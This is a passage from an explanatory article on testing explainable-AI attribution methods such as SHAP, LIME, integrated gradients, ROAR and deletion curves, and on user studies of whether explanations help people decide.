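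The study's standard is stricter than faithfulness because only features that carry information about the label should receive attribution. A network may have to process a watermark to detect the fur underneath, and a faithful map could then highlight the watermark. The network trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when they appeared, so they did affect it. These points may explain some of the attribution in the second and third networks. But an auditor still needs to know whether a network uses the watermark as a clue, and the map would look much the same either way. The study used one type of network and each method's default settings, so other combinations might do better.

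Before explaining the real network, Zhou and colleagues suggest training one that must rely on a known cue and checking that the chosen method finds it. The results above are a reason to also test the method on a second network, one whose inputs contain the cue but whose task makes no use of it. These precautions address accidental errors, but the research that Sarpong and Commey review has established that a model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading, so an auditor should not rely on explanations alone.

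### Deletion and insertion

Planted cues test a method on specially prepared networks, while removal tests can be run on the network people want to explain. For a *deletion curve*, the tester removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each removal. An *insertion curve* starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly as features are removed and rise quickly as they are restored.

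Suppose a photograph has four patches. A network gives a 0.1 probability of "wolf" when all of them are blank. Restoring the snow adds 0.5, the head 0.2, the body 0.1 and the sky nothing. Map A ranks the patches in the order snow, head, body, sky, and Map B ranks them in the order head, body, snow, sky.

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
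| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.525 |

A smaller area under the curve is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion, so Map A scores better on both tests, although a person might find Map B more sensible.

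Deletion has the same weakness as changing one feature at a time. If either the snow or the head were enough for the prediction, removing only one of them would change nothing. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of case to show that removal tests can reject a correct attribution. An insertion curve has the opposite problem, since it gives all the credit to whichever of the two is inserted first.

A more general problem is that the network was not trained on photographs with blank patches. Its output may fall because the snow is hidden, or because a grey square with sharp edges is unlike its training images, and the tester can't separate the two effects. Blurred patches and SHAP's unrealistic substitutes for absent features have the same problem.

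### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this problem. The tester makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels (the top 30%, say) with a neutral colour, then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network saw blank pixels during training, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held information the network needed.

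But ROAR measures the accuracy of the new network, while the map explains the original one. Suppose the snow and the wolf's head are each enough to identify the animal perfectly, and the original network used only the snow. A correct map highlights the snow. When the snow is removed, the new network learns to use the head and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the correct map as a failure. Zhou and colleagues make this objection with two interchangeable features. ROAR measures how much information about the labels is left in the data, which may interest a scientist, but an auditor can't use it to learn what a particular network did.

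The blank areas can also carry information. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which the new network may recognize the species. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five methods at five levels of removal requires training 25 new networks, not counting repeats.

Another solution is to include incomplete pictures in the training data from the start. The FunnyBirds dataset consists of artificial birds made up of parts such as beaks, wings and tails, and some training images have parts missing. The tester can then remove a part without creating an unfamiliar input and measure its importance directly:

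importance of a part = output with the part − output without it

This describes the network being explained, so it avoids ROAR's main problem. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended the idea to bird silhouettes, time series and tables in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), and tested nine methods. On the silhouettes, no method closely matched the measured importances. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, scores ran from 0.29 for LIME to 0.38 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. On a test of whether a map separates important areas from randomly chosen ones, LIME scored best at 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance.

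On time series, Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 for similarity, compared with 0.52 for a method that masks whole stretches at random. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this is partly because Kernel SHAP treated every time step as a separate feature, and a series could have 1,251 steps.

On tables, the gradient scored 0.98, far above Kernel SHAP at 0.60 and LIME at 0.56. But the test "removed" a feature by lowering it by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. In the loan formula, small changes make late payments look more important than debt, while the applicant's SHAP values put debt first. A test that treats the effects of small changes as the truth would therefore penalise SHAP for correctly measuring something else. The recourse test of Bilodeau and colleagues has the same problem.

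### Preferences for words and positions

Zhou and colleagues planted a simple cue in beer reviews. They labelled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Some researchers treat these weights as explanations. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, although they were the only clue to the label in the text.

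In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) removed the cue altogether. In one of their datasets, each text was a random string of 20 commas and full stops with a random label. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each from different starting points. Because there was nothing to learn, the models classified new strings at about chance level. The researchers then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test strings and noted which symbol each method ranked first.

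An explanation method with no positional preference should rank each of the 20 positions first about 5% of the time. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but tended to rank full stops above commas. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the source of such patterns.

Some of these preferences may come from the models. A network that has memorized random labels could be more sensitive to the first symbol, and an explanation that points there would then be faithful. But the methods disagreed about the same trained models, so at least some of the preferences must come from the methods. The model with the stronger preference for certain symbols had the weaker preference for certain positions, so the newer model wasn't better overall. Kamp and colleagues found related patterns when they trained the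 models to detect English statements about causes. On both tasks, the method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased, and BERT's preference for certain positions arose mostly towards the end of the text.

An analyst can look for such preferences with the label randomization test. Suppose a bank explains a model that reads customers' complaints, and the first word ranks highest in 30% of the explanations. If it ranks highest about as often after the bank retrains the model on shuffled labels, the bank has no reason to think the first word matters.

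## Checking whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can match the model and still be useless to its reader, for instance if it doesn't help her tell when a prediction is wrong. To find out whether an explanation helps, testers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. They should show everyone the same cases and model scores, and randomly assign who also sees the explanation. If a bank compared loan officers who had a score and SHAP values with officers who had neither, any improvement might come from the score rather than the SHAP values.

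The tester should measure accuracy, time and confidence separately, because one can change without the others. It also helps to split accuracy by whether the model was right. For a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy = (share of cases the model gets right × how often people follow it on those) + (share it gets wrong × how often people overrule it on those)

Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and people follow 95% of its correct predictions and overrule half of its mistakes. They then decide correctly in 87.8% of cases. If an explanation makes the model more persuasive, they might follow 97% of the correct predictions but overrule only 40% of the mistakes. Their accuracy would then be 87.9%, so neither change would be apparent from overall accuracy alone.

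### A test of eight kinds of SHAP value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. Together, the participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of lending, income and risks in pregnancy.

The screen showed the model's risk score, how it compared with others, and the case's data. Except in the control reviews, the screen also showed a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The SHAP values came from one of eight formulations, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Participants judged each case risky or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

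The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An odds ratio is the odds with an explanation divided by the odds without one, so 1 means no difference. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.19 means their odds with one are 4 × 1.19 = 4.76, which is 82.6% accuracy. An odds ratio of 0.76 means their accuracy with an explanation is 75.2%.

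| How absent features are filled in | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual (from a changed case with a different outcome) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Baseline of means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Filtered conditional (only cases with certain model outputs) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
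| Joint marginal (each feature drawn separately) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Marginal rule | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Uniform (any value in the range) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |

The first two columns of ratios compare each formulation with no explanation, and the last compares it with the average explanation. No formulation reliably changed accuracy. The first three formulations clearly raised confidence. If 40% of reviews without an explanation had a "strong" rating, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. Median review time rose by 16% with the baseline of zeros and 11% with the uniform formulation, and changed little with the others.

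Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Their evidence is indirect, because they report confidence and accuracy but not how often an explanation led someone to accept a wrong score. They used neural networks to estimate the SHAP values, as FastSHAP does, and compared the estimates with a more careful Kernel SHAP calculation. The top feature matched 63% of the time for the conditional rule and 53% for the counterfactual formulation, against 80% to 90% for the others. This makes the rise in confidence more worrying, because the two formulations that raised it most were also the most likely to put the wrong feature first.

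The researchers also checked whether standard quality scores, such as deletion and insertion curves, predicted what participants thought of an explanation. No score was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Participants tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated the credit on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. The filtered conditional formulation had the best insertion score and the most concentrated credit, yet participants found it confusing.

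These quality scores can still measure whether an explanation matches the model, as intended. The chart also showed only four features for every formulation, which hid much of the difference in concentration between them. The analysis covered clarity and confidence, so it doesn't show whether any score predicts better decisions.

The accuracy results are imprecise, with only about 415 reviews per condition if the cases were spread evenly. For the joint marginal formulation, the reported error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. From a baseline of 80% accuracy, this range corresponds to 77% to 87%, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. With only five professionals, the study provides little evidence about experts in particular, and its controlled sessions can't show how analysts would adapt over months of use.

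### When people and models are equally good

Earlier experiments often found that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the model alone did even better in those experiments. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model alone 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy in these experiments just by persuading people to accept the model's answer.

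Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the model's answer, accuracy was 88%.

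In all three tasks, no explanation, even one written by a person, helped people significantly more than seeing the model's confidence did. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but for book reviews it raised their accuracy on the model's mistakes by about 5%.

The explanations may have worked mainly as arguments for the model's answers. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, and a good argument for a wrong answer can easily convince people. Among the people who saw explanations and described how they used the model, only about 5% said they had used the explanations to check its reasoning, and another 9% said the highlights helped them read faster. The participants were online workers doing tasks that need no training, so doctors or fraud analysts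 might behave differently.

### Explanations that people could check

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reviews of experiments with users concluded that explanations could not account for improvements in performance. But *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found clear gains among experienced workers. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

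| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | 10.71 | 10.29 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one. Heatmaps raised it in both experiments without slowing participants down, but only the factory workers got better at catching the model's mistakes. The radiologists improved because they followed its correct predictions more often. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of the images with lesions, 90.4%, so the heatmaps reduced false alarms but not missed lesions.

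A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a part is missing, and the workers also had a picture of a faultless board to compare it with. An analyst who reads that a customer's age is high has no similar way to check whether a payment is fraudulent. A faint lesion is harder to check than a missing part but easier than fraud. These differences may be why the results vary so much, although none of these experiments varied how easily people could check an explanation.

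The heatmaps may also have helped without giving anyone insight into the model. People who saw only a score had no hint about where to look, and a circle drawn around the suspected defect by some other program might have worked just as well. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful, so the two properties need separate tests. The factory gain also depended on how workers performed without heatmaps. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and workers who saw only a score did worse because they overruled the model. Still, 73.1% of those with heatmaps beat the model.

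### Whether seeing the formula helps

Interpretable models need the same kind of test. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and everyone saw the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

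People who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. For ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of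 bedrooms and bathrooms.

This counts against the idea that a loan officer with a readable formula will catch its mistakes while going through applications, but not against reading the formula beforehand. The researchers found the three-bathroom case because they could see the large weight on bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor could search a lender's formula for weak points in the same way, then add an on-screen warning for the applications they affect. The lender could also ask officers for their own judgment before showing them the score. Both measures would work with a black box too, but someone would first have to find its weak points another way.

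The experiments tested one linear model on people with no special knowledge of property. Other kinds of model may be easier to use, but making a model more readable for a particular person is difficult. Rosenberger and colleagues had 108 people act as managers of a bike-hire company and study EBMs that predicted demand. For some of them, an algorithm chose among 92 versions with similar accuracy, which differed in their features, the detail of their curves and their number of pairwise terms. The algorithm chose different versions for different people, but this tailoring didn't significantly change the quality of what people learned from the models or how well they felt they understood them. Both groups felt they understood the models well.

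### What practitioners do when methods disagree

People who build models often have several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

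Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest compares the top k features of two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and *sign agreement* counts it only if it has the same sign. For the loan applicant, late payments rank first and debt second by gradient, and the order is reversed by SHAP value. Both lists have the same top two features, and all four values are positive, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, but rank agreement is 0. Both rankings are correct, because gradients and SHAP values measure different things.

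Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and was similar or worse for more complex models. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Agreement on photographs also depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each photograph, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

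In a separate study, 13 academic researchers and 12 people from industry each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network that predicted COMPAS scores. When they thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. In 86% of responses, they either used what Krishna and colleagues call an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. They had little other basis for choosing, because they couldn't query the network. At work they could query their models, but a habit of trusting the familiar method wouldn't prompt them to do so.

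Sarpong and Commey suggest a better routine, in which the analyst checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, then measures each method's estimation error against a longer run. A disagreement is a real conflict only if it remains after these checks. Most disagreements will resemble the loan example, where the analyst should choose the method that answers the reader's question. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two methods can share a fault, such as running the model on unrealistic inputs.

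### What a written explanation should state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, the features and any grouping, the baseline or background data, the value function, and the estimator. It also covers the method's mathematical properties, the size of its error, its results on a randomization test and on measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. They present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

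The checklist has no separate entry for the reader's question or the model's version. A lender needs both, because it may retrain its model between refusing an applicant and answering her complaint. With those added, the record for the loan applicant could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is her predicted risk above average? |
| Model and output | Loan formula, the version used on the day of the decision; chance of default in percentage points |
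| Features | Late payments, debt and income, not grouped |
| Value function | Marginal rule |
| Background data | All past applicants in the training data; average prediction 12% |
| Estimator | Exact formula for linear models |
| Result | Debt +5, late payments +4, income −1 |
| Variation | None from sampling; values may change if the lender retrains the model or changes the background data |
| Tests | The values add up to the 8-point difference; changing each entry moves the output by the expected amount |
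| Limits | Does not show what causes default |

For a black box, the entry on variation would need to include the spread over repeated runs, and the entry on tests would need to include the number of cases and any failures. A report that ranks features over many cases should also give each feature's direction, or state that it has none. Kim and colleagues point out that a feature that raises the output when its value is very low or very high can have the largest average absolute SHAP value but no overall direction.

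The applicant herself needs a shorter explanation. The lender could write: "Our model estimated your risk of default at 20%, compared with an average of 12%. Your debt added 5 points, your late payments added 4, and your income subtracted 1. We refuse applications above 19.5%. With $1,000 less debt, and everything else the same, your application would have passed." To test the letter, the lender could send some applicants a version without the last two sentences, then ask both groups what change would have got them the loan.
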